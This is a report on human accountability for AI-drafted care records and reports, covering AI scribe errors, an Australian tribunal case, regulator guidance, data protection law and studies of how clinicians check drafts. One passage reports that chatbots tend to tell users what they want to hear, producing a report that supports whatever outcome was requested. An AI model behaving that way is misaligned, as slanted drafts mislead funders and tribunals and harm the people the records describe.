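# Human accountability for AI-drafted reports and records in regulated care services

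## How AI drafts care documents and what can go wrong in them

Regulated care services are disability support, aged care, social work and health services whose providers or workers answer to a statutory regulator. In England, for example, social workers are personally registered, while care assistants usually aren't and work for a registered provider. People in these jobs spend much of their time writing. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for England's Department for Education, cites a survey of 350 social workers who worked 45 hours a week on average. They spent 11 of those hours face to face with children, parents and carers, and 29 at a computer or on paperwork.

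AI systems now help write care documents. An AI draft is text that an AI system has produced for a professional document and that no person has yet approved. A professional reads the draft, perhaps changes it, and signs it. The person the document is about is called the participant, a term from Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds disability support. The term can also describe a patient, a care home resident or a social worker's client.

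### Which documents matter most

A single progress note, which records a shift, a visit or a phone call, carries the least weight, and an error in one seldom changes anyone's life. But notes accumulate, and people go back to them. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway in Scotland, said that adults return to ask for their childhood files and find in them a record of their life. He was speaking in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar from CELCIS, a children's care centre at the University of Strathclyde.

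More depends on an assessment, because it sets out what a person can do, what they need help with and what risks they face. Plans turn those findings into instructions for staff. A care plan covers what to do each day, and a behaviour support plan covers how to respond when someone's behaviour could cause harm, sometimes with restrictions such as a locked kitchen.

Reports for funders, tribunals and courts come at the top, above assessments and progress notes. Their readers may never meet the participant, and decide how many hours of support to pay for, or where a child will live, largely from the report. The NDIS alone had 761,442 active participant plans at the end of 2025. An error in a progress note can also reach an assessment and then a tribunal report, where it looks well established because it appears in all three documents.

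### From a conversation to a note

An AI scribe records a conversation, transcribes it and summarises it into a note or template. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies from dentistry and wider healthcare, breaks this work into five steps, and something different can go wrong at each.

The scribe begins by recording audio, which a poor microphone or a radio in the next room will spoil. Some patients in the studies also said they would censor themselves with a scribe running. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, asks whether notes will come to hold only what people said, and lose body language, silences and movement. If so, an occupational therapist's notes on watching someone cross a kitchen could miss most of the visit.

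Speech recognition software then turns the audio into text and labels who spoke. Even when the average error rate is low, one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test in which a system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Software also tends to drop or mistranscribe "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which is a problem when one of them was the answer to a question. Accuracy appears lower for people with speech impairments or dementia and for non-native English speakers, and one study of home nursing found more errors for Black patients than for white patients. Care services work with people from all these groups every day, so tests on volunteers with clear voices will probably overstate the tools' accuracy in care.

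Next, a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) condenses the transcript and arranges it under headings. This step calls for judgement about what matters, and when different scribes were given the same encounter, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. The model may add a finding, omit one, put a correct detail under the wrong heading or pad the note with trivia. In the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described records that covered the weather or someone's pets when the important matter was a child's distress at her parents' fighting.

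A summary can also shift in tone without containing a plain mistake. Parker reports an experiment by Sam Rickman, who had language models produce 30,000 summaries of real case notes on more than 600 people, changing only the gender. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Google's Gemma described a Mr Jones as "unable to access the community", but wrote that a Mrs Jones with the same case notes managed her daily activities despite her problems. The word "unable" can therefore come from the software rather than the facts. Both models are older, and a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

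The professional then reviews the draft. Omissions are hard to catch because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. The last step is filing. Many AI scribes still require the user to copy the text and paste it into the records system, so an accurate note can end up in the wrong person's file.

### From notes to a report

A professional can use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT without recording anything. They type or paste in notes, add an instruction such as "write this up as a functional assessment", and get back continuous prose. Beth Weaver, a professor of social work at Strathclyde, said in CELCIS's *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026) that practitioners in her team's research valued using AI to turn bullet points into a cohesive narrative.

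Trouble can start with what someone pastes into the chatbot. If the notes leave out a fall, the chatbot has no information about it. If last year's report is included, the draft may present old problems as current. Pasting a participant's details into a consumer tool also raises confidentiality questions, even before the chatbot produces a draft.

The instruction also affects the draft. Weaver warned that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear. A request for a report "supporting overnight care" is likely to produce one, whatever the notes contain.

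When a model turns bullet points into a paragraph, it can add details that aren't in the notes. "Left stove on" records only an event. A full paragraph would usually also give a cause, a frequency and a consequence, and the model can supply all three in a confident professional voice without any evidence. It can also make up references to research. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, note that the output of these tools is fluent whether or not it is correct.

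A professional who drafts with a chatbot reviews and files the document as a scribe user would, but may have much less to check it against. The source record is the evidence a document should rest on: recordings, transcripts, the professional's own notes, test results and earlier files. A chatbot user may have only a page of rough notes and a memory of the visit. Scribe users can end up in the same position because some products automatically delete the audio, which protects privacy but also removes evidence.

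Many people combine the two methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation for adult social care. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some of them used a transcription tool to take notes while travelling between appointments, and that some wanted only the transcript and ignored the summary. Some tools now go beyond note-taking and generate recommendations from a transcript, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*.

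### The errors, and the person who signs

A hallucination is content in a draft that has no basis in the source record. One social worker in the Ada Lovelace interviews found that an AI-generated record described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation, and removed the passage before filing the record.

An omission is something important in the source record that the draft leaves out. For example, a note might describe a man's shopping trip but leave out that he told his support worker he had stopped taking his epilepsy tablets. In the tests O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, omissions were more common than hallucinations.

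Misattribution means recording one person's words or actions as another's. For example, a daughter might say "Mum should be in a home", and the assessment records this as the mother's wish. Because the words were spoken in the conversation, a search of the transcript would appear to confirm the record.

Catching such errors requires verification, which means checking the draft against the source record and one's own judgement, and correcting it. Sign-off, or approving the document, can happen without verification, and the signature does not show whether anyone verified the draft.

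Accountability, which is separate from doing the task, means having to explain and justify a document's content and bear the consequences if it is wrong. Morgan likened his council's AI scribe to a Dictaphone and a typist in one, and nobody thought the typist was accountable for what a letter said. The comparison works for accountability but understates the risk, because a typist did not decide which parts of a conversation to leave out. O'Kane and colleagues describe an AI-generated note as a version of the consultation written by neither of the people present. One of those people still has to defend it, on terms that regulators and employers set.

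Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. O'Kane and colleagues expect the risk to grow as drafts read better, because a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough one.

### Who uses these tools, and what they gain

Nobody has a clean count of users. Surveys define AI differently, and they mostly reach people who chose to answer.

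Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* reports that 30% of 861 UK social work practitioners polled in 2025 used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 in an earlier poll. According to Parker, 85 local authorities had the same transcription tool that year. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found higher use in the US, where 63.5% of 1,179 social workers surveyed between October 2025 and February 2026 used AI in their current role. The share was 29.1% for clinical documentation and 32.5% for correspondence and reporting. More respondents used ChatGPT or another OpenAI product (44.7%) than AI made for human services (11.9%), which suggests that a good deal of the drafting goes through general chatbots.

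Disability services seem to be at a similar stage, though the evidence is weaker. Among Borah's respondents who worked in developmental disabilities, 73.3% used AI for something. ANCOR's *Provider Perspectives on AI* (2026) reports that 52% of people polled at a US conference said their organisation used AI tools, but only 32% said it had a policy on them. The conference belonged to a software company that sells to these providers, so the audience was not a neutral sample. In Australia, del Rio, Nelson and Hitch surveyed 53 therapists at one Melbourne health service for *Occupational therapists' perceptions of artificial intelligence* (2026). Over half used AI platforms, mainly ChatGPT, and as a group they rated their knowledge of AI between poor and fair.

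In health care, Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a survey of 1,005 UK general practitioners in which one in four used generative chatbots in 2025, up from about one in five. In their own survey at a Romanian hospital, 56 of 126 staff (44.4%) used such tools for clinical documents at least weekly. Much larger figures tend to measure access. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that 98% of GPs have access to AI transcription through one digital platform, Accurx. Access can far exceed regular use, as in Dumfries and Galloway, where Morgan's department trained 1,100 staff and had about 300 regular users.

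There is almost no data on AI drafting in aged care. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings from the 2025 adult social care provider technology survey* (2026) covers 1,085 English providers but has no category for it. Yet 80% of registered providers had digital care records by July 2025, and staff would paste AI drafts into those systems.

Users mostly report relief. Morgan said that staff in the Dumfries and Galloway pilot saved up to nine hours a week on administration. Some of the Ada Lovelace interviewees had halved their writing time, while others saved two or three minutes at a time. Several said they were working roughly nine-to-five hours for the first time in years, and many felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes. In Borah's survey, about 71% of those who rated AI for clinical documentation called it very or extremely useful.

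*Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports that at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, the share of surveyed clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6% to 29.4% after 42 days with a scribe. That is a very large drop for six weeks, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison among people who answered a survey, and other evidence is less favourable. O'Kane and colleagues describe a randomised trial of two commercial scribes in which only one reduced note-writing time compared with usual care. They also found that studies with declared financial ties to a product reported time savings more consistently than studies without them. In the Romanian hospital, regular users had slightly lower documentation burden and exhaustion than their colleagues, but the differences were too uncertain to count as a benefit.

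AI drafting probably does give many workers some relief, but it is unclear how much. They also have to spend some of the time they save checking the drafts.

### Dana's report

This invented case shows these errors in one document. An occupational therapist, who assesses how people manage everyday tasks, visits Dana. Dana is 34, has a brain injury and lives alone in a suburban flat. The therapist notes that Dana made tea unaided, that she left the stove on once and that she has fallen twice since March. Dana said, "I can cook if someone's in the room." She doesn't want anyone there at night.

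The therapist gives these notes to an AI tool and asks for a report to Dana's funder. The draft states that Dana "is unable to prepare meals" and omits the falls. It also cites a study that does not exist and recommends 15 hours of support a week plus overnight checks.

The invented study is the clearest hallucination. "Unable to prepare meals" is also a hallucination. The stove comes closest to supporting it, but the tea and Dana's own statement count against it. The missing falls are an omission. The overnight checks go against what Dana wants, so they fail to respect the participant's voice, meaning her own words, wishes and disagreements, recorded as hers.

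The draft exaggerates Dana's difficulty in the kitchen but obscures the falls, which may be the best reason in the notes for someone to check on her. The therapist therefore can't correct the draft just by toning it down. Fifteen hours might be about right, but the notes don't show how to arrive at that number.

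## What signing an AI-drafted document commits the professional to

If Dana's therapist signed that draft, someone at the funding agency, or later at a tribunal, could ask where the 15 hours came from. An Australian tribunal asked a physiotherapist similar questions in *Butler and National Disability Insurance Agency* [2025] ARTA 1579. She had used an AI program to help write her report, and several of her answers did not satisfy the tribunal.

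### The Butler decision

The Administrative Review Tribunal reviews decisions by Australian government agencies, including the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the NDIS. In this case a participant wanted more than her existing $202,000 support package, according to *AI and accountability in physiotherapy*, an Australian Physiotherapy Association article by the head of an AI scribe company. She relied partly on reports from two physiotherapists, but the tribunal upheld the agency's decision. Madden's legal blog post *NDIS* (2025) reproduces the tribunal's paragraph explaining why the reports were of little help.

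Both physiotherapists insisted that they had read their reports in detail. But one could not explain why hers had at first described the participant's location as "rural" when the participant lived in an urban area. The error mattered because the location was one of her reasons for the supports she recommended.

The same physiotherapist could not account for the words "minimum necessary", which her report applied to the supports the participant had asked for. She accepted that she was the author but did not recall using the phrase. The AI program might have added it, she said, or her supervisor might have, without discussing it with her. The NDIS funds supports that are "reasonable and necessary", so the wording mattered. It turned a participant's request into a professional opinion that nothing less would do, and nobody could tell the tribunal whose opinion it was. (The association's article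 attributes the "rural" and "minimum necessary" problems to different physiotherapists, but the tribunal put both to the same one.)

She also could not satisfy the tribunal that anyone had checked all the citations, and someone else had to correct some of them. The paragraph doesn't suggest that the references were fictitious, which was a problem in a separate tribunal case.

The two physiotherapists' reports would probably have been of limited help to the tribunal even without the AI program. Both physiotherapists had only limited contact with the participant, by telehealth, and their reports appeared to rest entirely on material she had given them. The tribunal also found little assistance in the evidence of a third practitioner, who had mostly compiled information from other people, although it did not mention AI in connection with her report.

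Tribunal senior member Bertus de Villiers did not object to practitioners using AI to write up "observations and assessments made personally by the practitioner", as long as they remained "responsible and accountable for the content of a report". The word "personally" limits that permission. It clearly covers a physiotherapist who watches someone climb the stairs and dictates what she saw, but a physiotherapist who pastes in a participant's own documents and asks for a report has made few observations for the AI to write up.

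The case implies that anyone about to sign should be able to say where each statement came from and why each conclusion follows. Dana's therapist could do this for the stove incident, but not for the line about meals or the 15 hours.

Reading the draft closely isn't enough to pass, since both physiotherapists said they had done that. *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (British Association of Social Workers, 2025) points out that writing information down helps a practitioner understand a case. Someone who writes a report from scratch has to work out the reasons along the way, whereas someone who signs an AI draft has to reconstruct them afterwards and may find that there weren't any.

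Butler is one member's assessment of the evidence in one case, and it does not bind other members. It also concerned the participant's funding package, not the physiotherapists' registration, and it was the participant who did not get the extra support.

### What the tribunal now requires

The tribunal has since written most of that test into its rules. The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) expert evidence direction, which took effect on 2 March 2026, requires experts to give the sources of the facts and assumptions behind a report and the reasons for any opinion. They must also state whether the report includes AI-generated content. If it does, they must identify that content and the application that produced it, and certify that they have personally checked all of it, including any research cited in support, so a supervisor's check would not be enough.

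Experts also sign a declaration that they have withheld nothing significant. An unnoticed omission, such as Dana's falls, could make that declaration wrong even if every sentence in the report were accurate.

The direction covers reports prepared for tribunal proceedings, but it can also affect older reports. The agency's file goes to the tribunal at the start of a review and may include such reports. A party who wants to rely particularly on one should consider asking its author for any missing information. A therapist could therefore be asked for this information long after writing an ordinary funding report, and perhaps after an AI scribe has deleted the recording.

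On 20 August 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal (2026) issued a further direction, on generative AI, which applies to everyone involved in a case. Anyone who uses AI must independently verify the material before relying on it. They may not rely only on an AI tool to verify its own output, and the tribunal warns that a tool may confirm information that is wrong. They must also be able to explain which tool they used, how they used it, and who checked the output and how.

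The same direction requires disclosure when a tool has summarised or analysed information that a witness relies on for a fact or an opinion. That seems to cover an AI scribe's summary of a home visit, even if the therapist then writes the report unaided. A disclosure of a sentence or two near the start of the document is enough. If people ignore the rules, the tribunal can give the material no weight, or order them to correct or withdraw it.

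In a June 2026 speech, the tribunal's president, Emilios Kyrou, explained why expert reports need special treatment. Kyrou (2026) said that tribunal members can check most factual and legal submissions themselves, but are less likely to notice an error or a hallucination in an expert report because it may cover specialised topics outside their knowledge. A tribunal member could more easily miss a confident but wrong account of how a brain injury affects cooking than a wrong account of the law.

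How much of a report AI may write is less settled. The law firm Moray & Agnew (2026) suggests that the proportion of AI content could affect a report's weight, which is plausible. It also says that opinions containing AI content are likely to breach the expert's duties. That seems too strong, because the expert evidence direction expressly provides for AI content that the expert has checked.

Other Australian tribunals and courts are stricter, so a report that is acceptable in one place may break the rules in another. The New South Wales Civil and Administrative Tribunal does not allow the use of AI to generate content for an expert report without the tribunal's permission, according to Digital Watch's *Generative AI guidance issued by Australia’s New South Wales tribunal*. The state's Supreme Court bans the use of AI to generate the content of affidavits and witness statements.

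### Behaviour support plans and de-identification

The NDIS Quality and Safeguards Commission, which regulates NDIS providers, allows them to use AI to develop and review behaviour support plans if they meet their legal obligations. Its *Use of artificial intelligence in the development of behaviour support plans* (February 2026) does not endorse AI tools. The Commission expects providers to de-identify all the information they enter and to disclose no participant's personal information to an AI system. It warns that giving sensitive information to a platform such as ChatGPT without safeguards may breach the NDIS Code of Conduct.

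When developing each plan, specialist behaviour support providers must still consult the participant, their family, carers and guardian, and the providers and support workers involved. An AI system can produce a plausible plan without anyone having spoken to the participant. A practitioner who skipped that conversation could not make up for it by checking the text.

This position applies only to behaviour support plans, not to progress notes, functional assessments or funding reports such as Dana's. Privacy law and the Code of Conduct still apply to those other documents.

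De-identification is manageable when a practitioner types notes into a chatbot. They can replace the name, remove the address and change "her brother Luke" to "a relative". Even then, an unusual history may identify a person in a small town, and someone has to put the right details back afterwards without mixing people up.

Keeping personal information out of the system is much harder with an AI scribe, because the recording contains the participant's voice and people say names, places and diagnoses. Software can remove names from a transcript, but only after a speech recognition system has processed the identifiable audio. On a literal reading of the Commission's position, that system has already received personal information. The Commission does not distinguish between a public chatbot and a scribe with a strict privacy contract, though several of its concerns, such as overseas storage,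 apply more to some products than to others.

In *Meeting your professional obligations when using Artificial Intelligence in healthcare*, Australia's health practitioner regulator, Ahpra, accepts that AI scribes generally need personal data and requires practitioners to obtain the patient's informed consent. Practitioners should ideally note the patient's response in the health record. Recording a private conversation without consent may be a crime.

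A psychologist who writes behaviour support plans may have to satisfy both Ahpra and the Commission, and the Commission still expects de-identified input even when there is consent under Ahpra's guidance. The cautious course is to take notes by hand and give an AI tool only a de-identified version, though this loses much of the time an AI scribe would save.

### What professional regulators expect

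Ahpra oversees practitioners in 16 professions, including occupational therapists, physiotherapists and psychologists but not social workers or disability support workers. Its AI guidance dates from 22 August 2024. The law firm Gadens lists that version as the latest in its table of current guidance, and the Australian Physiotherapy Association (2026) was still referring members to it in August 2026.

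Ahpra's guidance applies existing codes of conduct to AI. Practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and must apply human judgement to any AI output. Those who use an AI scribe must check that the record is relevant as well as accurate, so a note full of true but trivial details could fall short. Ahpra expects practitioners to read the product information, including how the developer trained and tested the tool and what it shouldn't be used for. They should also ask their insurer if they are unsure whether their policy covers AI use.

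Approval by the medical devices regulator doesn't reduce any of these duties. Most scribes don't need approval anyway, because their makers intend them for general purposes rather than for diagnosis or treatment.

Among the social work regulators of the UK nations, the Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), which also registers many care workers, gives the plainest instructions. Its *Safe use of artificial intelligence (AI)* states, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." Staff must always check AI-generated information, obtain consent when they use AI in someone's care, and report inaccuracies to their manager straight away. They must use only tools that their organisation has approved.

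These principles are short, and the SSSC is still developing fuller guidance. Holyrood's *National guidance cautions Scottish public sector on AI use* (2026) reports that new government guidance for Scottish public bodies also keeps people responsible for decisions and advises against using AI where nobody can explain or properly review a decision.

England relies more on general standards. Social Work England's professional standards require social workers to keep clear, accurate and up-to-date records that document how they reach their decisions. This is close to the Butler test, although the standard does not mention AI. Bromley Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a manual for its adult social care staff, notes that the field has no statutory guidance on AI but that the professional standards still apply.

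Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* summarises research the regulator commissioned in 2025. The researchers found that it was not always clear whether the social worker, the line manager or the software's maker was responsible for AI output. Many respondents thought social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their own records, and that employers had duties to choose tools carefully and supervise their use. Of the 155 social workers surveyed, 24% had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Had they been working in Scotland, some of them might have been breaking the SSSC's rule on approved tools.

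The regulator endorsed a recommendation to consider updating its standards. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a roundtable the regulator hosted in May 2026. Some participants worried that prescriptive guidance might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. Others pointed out that such guidance would quickly become outdated, and some preferred broad principles.

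A rule such as "check the draft against your notes" doesn't take responsibility away from the person who has to follow it, so the worry about accountability seems overstated. The worry that rules will become outdated is stronger, because those for particular products or features could be obsolete within months.

In Wales, Social Care Wales' *Social work practice guidance* requires social workers to be truthful and reliable in their communication. A social worker who signs an assessment containing an AI hallucination could be in difficulty under that rule even if nobody meant to deceive. Social Care Wales, the regulator, launched an AI guide for social care in July 2025 and added new resources a year later. Northern Ireland's regulator, the NISCC, refers social workers to guidance from BASW, a professional association that cannot strike anyone off a register. BASW tells social workers to check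 AI output because their code of ethics requires accurate records.

The regulators differ mainly in how much they spell out. Ahpra and the SSSC explicitly tell professionals to check AI output, while a social worker in England has to infer that duty from a general standard on records. Signing an unchecked draft would be hard to defend in any of these jurisdictions.

### Whether the law on automated decisions reaches drafting tools

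Professional codes deal with who answers for a document. Data protection law deals with whether a person really took part in a decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect, such as the loss of a care package. There are exceptions, including explicit consent. An organisation can't avoid the rule just by having someone click "approve". EU data protection authorities say in their guidelines that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

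The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR on 5 February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tighter limits on significant decisions that use health data, as most care decisions do. Organisations that automate a significant decision must tell the person about it, let them challenge it, and provide human intervention if they ask for it.

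An AI system that drafts a progress note does not usually fall under either law, because a note is not a decision. A therapist who recommends 15 hours of support isn't usually the person who grants them. The general EU and UK duty to keep personal data accurate is more directly relevant. It applies to the false claim that Dana can't prepare meals, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The rules on automated decisions could still apply to a tool that recommends an outcome. In the SCHUFA case in 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. Similar reasoning might apply if a tool calculates weekly support hours, a professional signs without considering the figure, and the funder nearly always adopts it. The professional and the funder might each assume that the other checks the figure. A court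 could reasonably ask whether any person made the decision, though the SCHUFA judgment does not settle that example and does not bind UK courts.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness is a modest requirement, because a therapist can know all about automation bias and still not notice that a draft leaves out two falls.

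Article 14 probably does not apply to most drafting tools. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services. An AI scribe that summarises a visit is unlikely to qualify, and the Act exempts some tools that only perform narrow or preparatory tasks. A system that assesses a person's needs and recommends how much public support to give them is much more likely to qualify, especially because the exemption does not cover systems that profile people.

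The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including eligibility for public services, so Article 14 does not yet bind the developers of such systems. As EU law, it also would not normally govern a tool that a British or Australian service uses in its own country.

### Australia's disclosure duty

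Australia's Privacy Act has no equivalent of Article 22, but a new transparency duty begins on 10 December 2026. According to Barrett's *AI in the NDIS*, organisations will have to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially assist in making, decisions that significantly affect a person's rights or interests. These include decisions about access to a significant service or support. The duty does not prohibit automation. It also does not require organisations to notify each person separately, so a participant who never opens the privacy policy may not find out about this use.

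An NDIS plan is an example of such a decision. The NDIA is preparing to use a budget model to help set funding, and says that trained staff will approve plans. But Barrett cites reports that staff will not be able to change the model's figure directly and will have to request a new assessment. If so, a person's approval would offer little protection. Barrett suggests asking whether the person could have reached a different conclusion, whether they had the information, authority and time to do so, and whether a record shows that they considered it.

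A therapist who uses AI only to tidy the wording of a report probably does not trigger the new duty. It is less clear whether the duty applies when a provider's software works out the recommended hours and the NDIA relies on them. The Act requires the program's contribution to be "substantially and directly related" to the decision. Because the duty has not started, no court has ruled on how close that connection must be.

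## How closely professionals check AI drafts in practice

Regulators and tribunals expect whoever signs an AI draft to have checked it. Most of the evidence on whether people in care services do this comes from one set of interviews, which the Ada Lovelace Institute published in February 2026. Some of the social workers interviewed spent two minutes on a check, while others spent an hour or more.

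Research on doctors is more quantitative. Studies have measured the errors in drafts and how much of the text reviewers change, but only one small study checked whether an invented detail remained after review.

### What social workers said about checking

The interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr. Bruff said in the CELCIS webinar that most of the 39 interviews were with social workers who had used the tools, but that his team also spoke to senior managers and experts from industry and universities. So fewer than 39 people described their own checking.

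Social workers accepted that correcting the draft was their job, but they differed widely on what that involved. Some, Bruff said, read it quickly for glaring errors before pasting the text into the council's system. Others checked line by line that the draft matched their experience of talking to a child, and some of them took so long that the tool saved them no time. CASCAIDr gives an hour for a careful check, and Parker writes that some people spent hours.

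Checking times probably vary partly because the documents differ. Two minutes might be enough for a note of a short phone call but far too little for a long assessment. Workload and attitude also seem to matter. CASCAIDr describes some staff who skimmed drafts under extreme time pressure, and others who thought the main risk was forgetting to press record. Staff who believe that have little reason to spend an hour looking for details the AI made up.

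The checks caught serious errors, but other errors got through. According to Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, the social worker who removed the invented suicidal ideation said it could have had implications "further on down the road" if it had reached the case note. Another interviewee had seen children's files with the wrong names because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft properly. A wrong name could lead a later reader to attribute one person's behaviour to another.

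Bruff said that no interviewee reported AI errors in their own finished records, though some were worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' work. Both statements can be sincere, because people correct the errors they notice and can't report the ones they miss, which a colleague reading the same file may notice.

The study is good evidence that badly checked drafts reach official files, but interviews can't establish even roughly how often this happens. Several people may have described the same bad file, and strange files are easy to remember. The councils couldn't supply a rate either, because their own evaluations mostly measured hours saved.

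Concern has grown since then. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found such errors. *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) reports a warning that social workers' use of these tools is "impacting the integrity of written documents". Estimating how often drafts contain errors, though, requires someone to check a batch of them.

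### Doctors who rated their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, health system who used an AI scribe for 7,545 clinic notes in July and August 2024 and agreed to rate some of the drafts. Each physician was supposed to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer despite reminders, and the final sample was 356.

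For each draft, the physician looked for four kinds of error and scored each one found from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it). An "accidental inclusion" was something discussed in the visit that the draft wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person.

| Type of error | Drafts with the error | Drafts where it scored 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
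| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no reported problem, and 19 (5.3%) had an error that scored 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common type of error, but hallucinations were more likely to be dangerous. About one in five hallucinations scored 4 or 5, compared with one in nine omissions. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes. Another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan. At a rate of 5.3%, someone who signs 20 notes a week would encounter a potentially serious error about once a week.

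The physicians who rated the drafts had seen the patients themselves and would sign the notes. They knew what had happened during the visits, usually rated the drafts the same day, and had a form that listed what to look for, so they may well have found more problems than they would in routine practice.

But these figures don't include errors that the physician failed to notice. If a draft left out a symptom and the physician had forgotten it too, the physician would rate the draft as complete. The true error rates are therefore probably higher. Taylor and colleagues can't say by how much, because they did not have other reviewers compare the drafts with transcripts, a step they recommend for future studies.

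The scribe's supplier separately measured how many words physicians changed. Because of technical problems, the note-by-note figures cover only 960 notes, nearly all from family practice and internal medicine. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across individual physicians.

Taylor and colleagues do not match the edits to the ratings, so it is unclear whether those 143 notes contained errors. If serious errors were as common in them as in the rated drafts, seven or eight entered patients' records with a serious error. The real number may be lower, since physicians are presumably more likely to leave a draft unedited when it has no errors.

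### What clinicians change

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They used software to mark every word that differed between the draft and the final version, then sorted 713 edited passages by subject. A passage could count under several subjects.

Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the edited passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3%, diagnoses in 25.9%, and social circumstances, such as who the patient lived with, in 17.8%. Swaps between everyday words and medical terms came up in 7.2%. These are shares of edited passages, not of notes, so the first figure does not mean that 40% of drafts had a test wrong.

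Many of the edits changed the meaning of the draft. Clinicians changed a hospital admission to an emergency department visit, corrected how often a patient should take a drug, and replaced "due to" with "likely due to" where the cause was uncertain. So at least some reviewers read the drafts closely enough to correct their content.

The sample can't show what these reviewers missed. Guo and colleagues chose notes that clinicians had edited, which excludes every note that somebody signed without a change. Errors can also survive in heavily edited notes. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose, the software won't mark it, because it marks only differences between the draft and the final version.

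The researchers also had no recordings to check against. They did not judge whether the drafts or the corrections were right, so a clinician who changed a correct dose to a wrong one would look like a careful reviewer in the data.

### The splint that nobody applied

Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, come closest to tracing an error from the AI draft to the finished note. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases in a simulated records system. After an hour's break, they wrote notes for the same cases by editing AI drafts. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds.

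The researchers audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the invented record, but the least experienced left it in.

One miss by one person is very weak evidence that junior staff are worse at spotting invented details, though they may well be, since they have seen fewer ordinary cases to compare a draft with. The physicians had also written up the same cases shortly beforehand, which made checking easier than usual, so it is a little worrying that one of them still missed an invented procedure.

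The researchers compared the six omissions in the AI drafts with notes that the physicians had written without AI. Those notes left out the same item 21 times out of 36. An AI draft with an omission is therefore not always worse than what a busy person would have written. The comparison does not show how often the physicians added the missing items when they edited the drafts.

Three other emergency physicians then rated all the notes without knowing which were which. They rated the unedited drafts slightly more correct than the edited versions, at 4.45 out of 5 against 4.38. The difference may not be real, because it was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each rater's first look at a case. Editing made the notes more concise but not measurably more correct, and both versions scored higher than the notes written by hand.

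Five of the six physicians also ended up with text closer to the AI draft than to the note they had written earlier that day. They may have thought the draft was better, as the raters did. Distinguishing that judgment from automation bias would take a controlled experiment.

### When clinicians reject the draft

Many clinicians don't accept what an AI system writes. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied a pilot at Stanford in which an AI system drafted replies to patients' messages. On average, clinicians used about 20% of the drafts.

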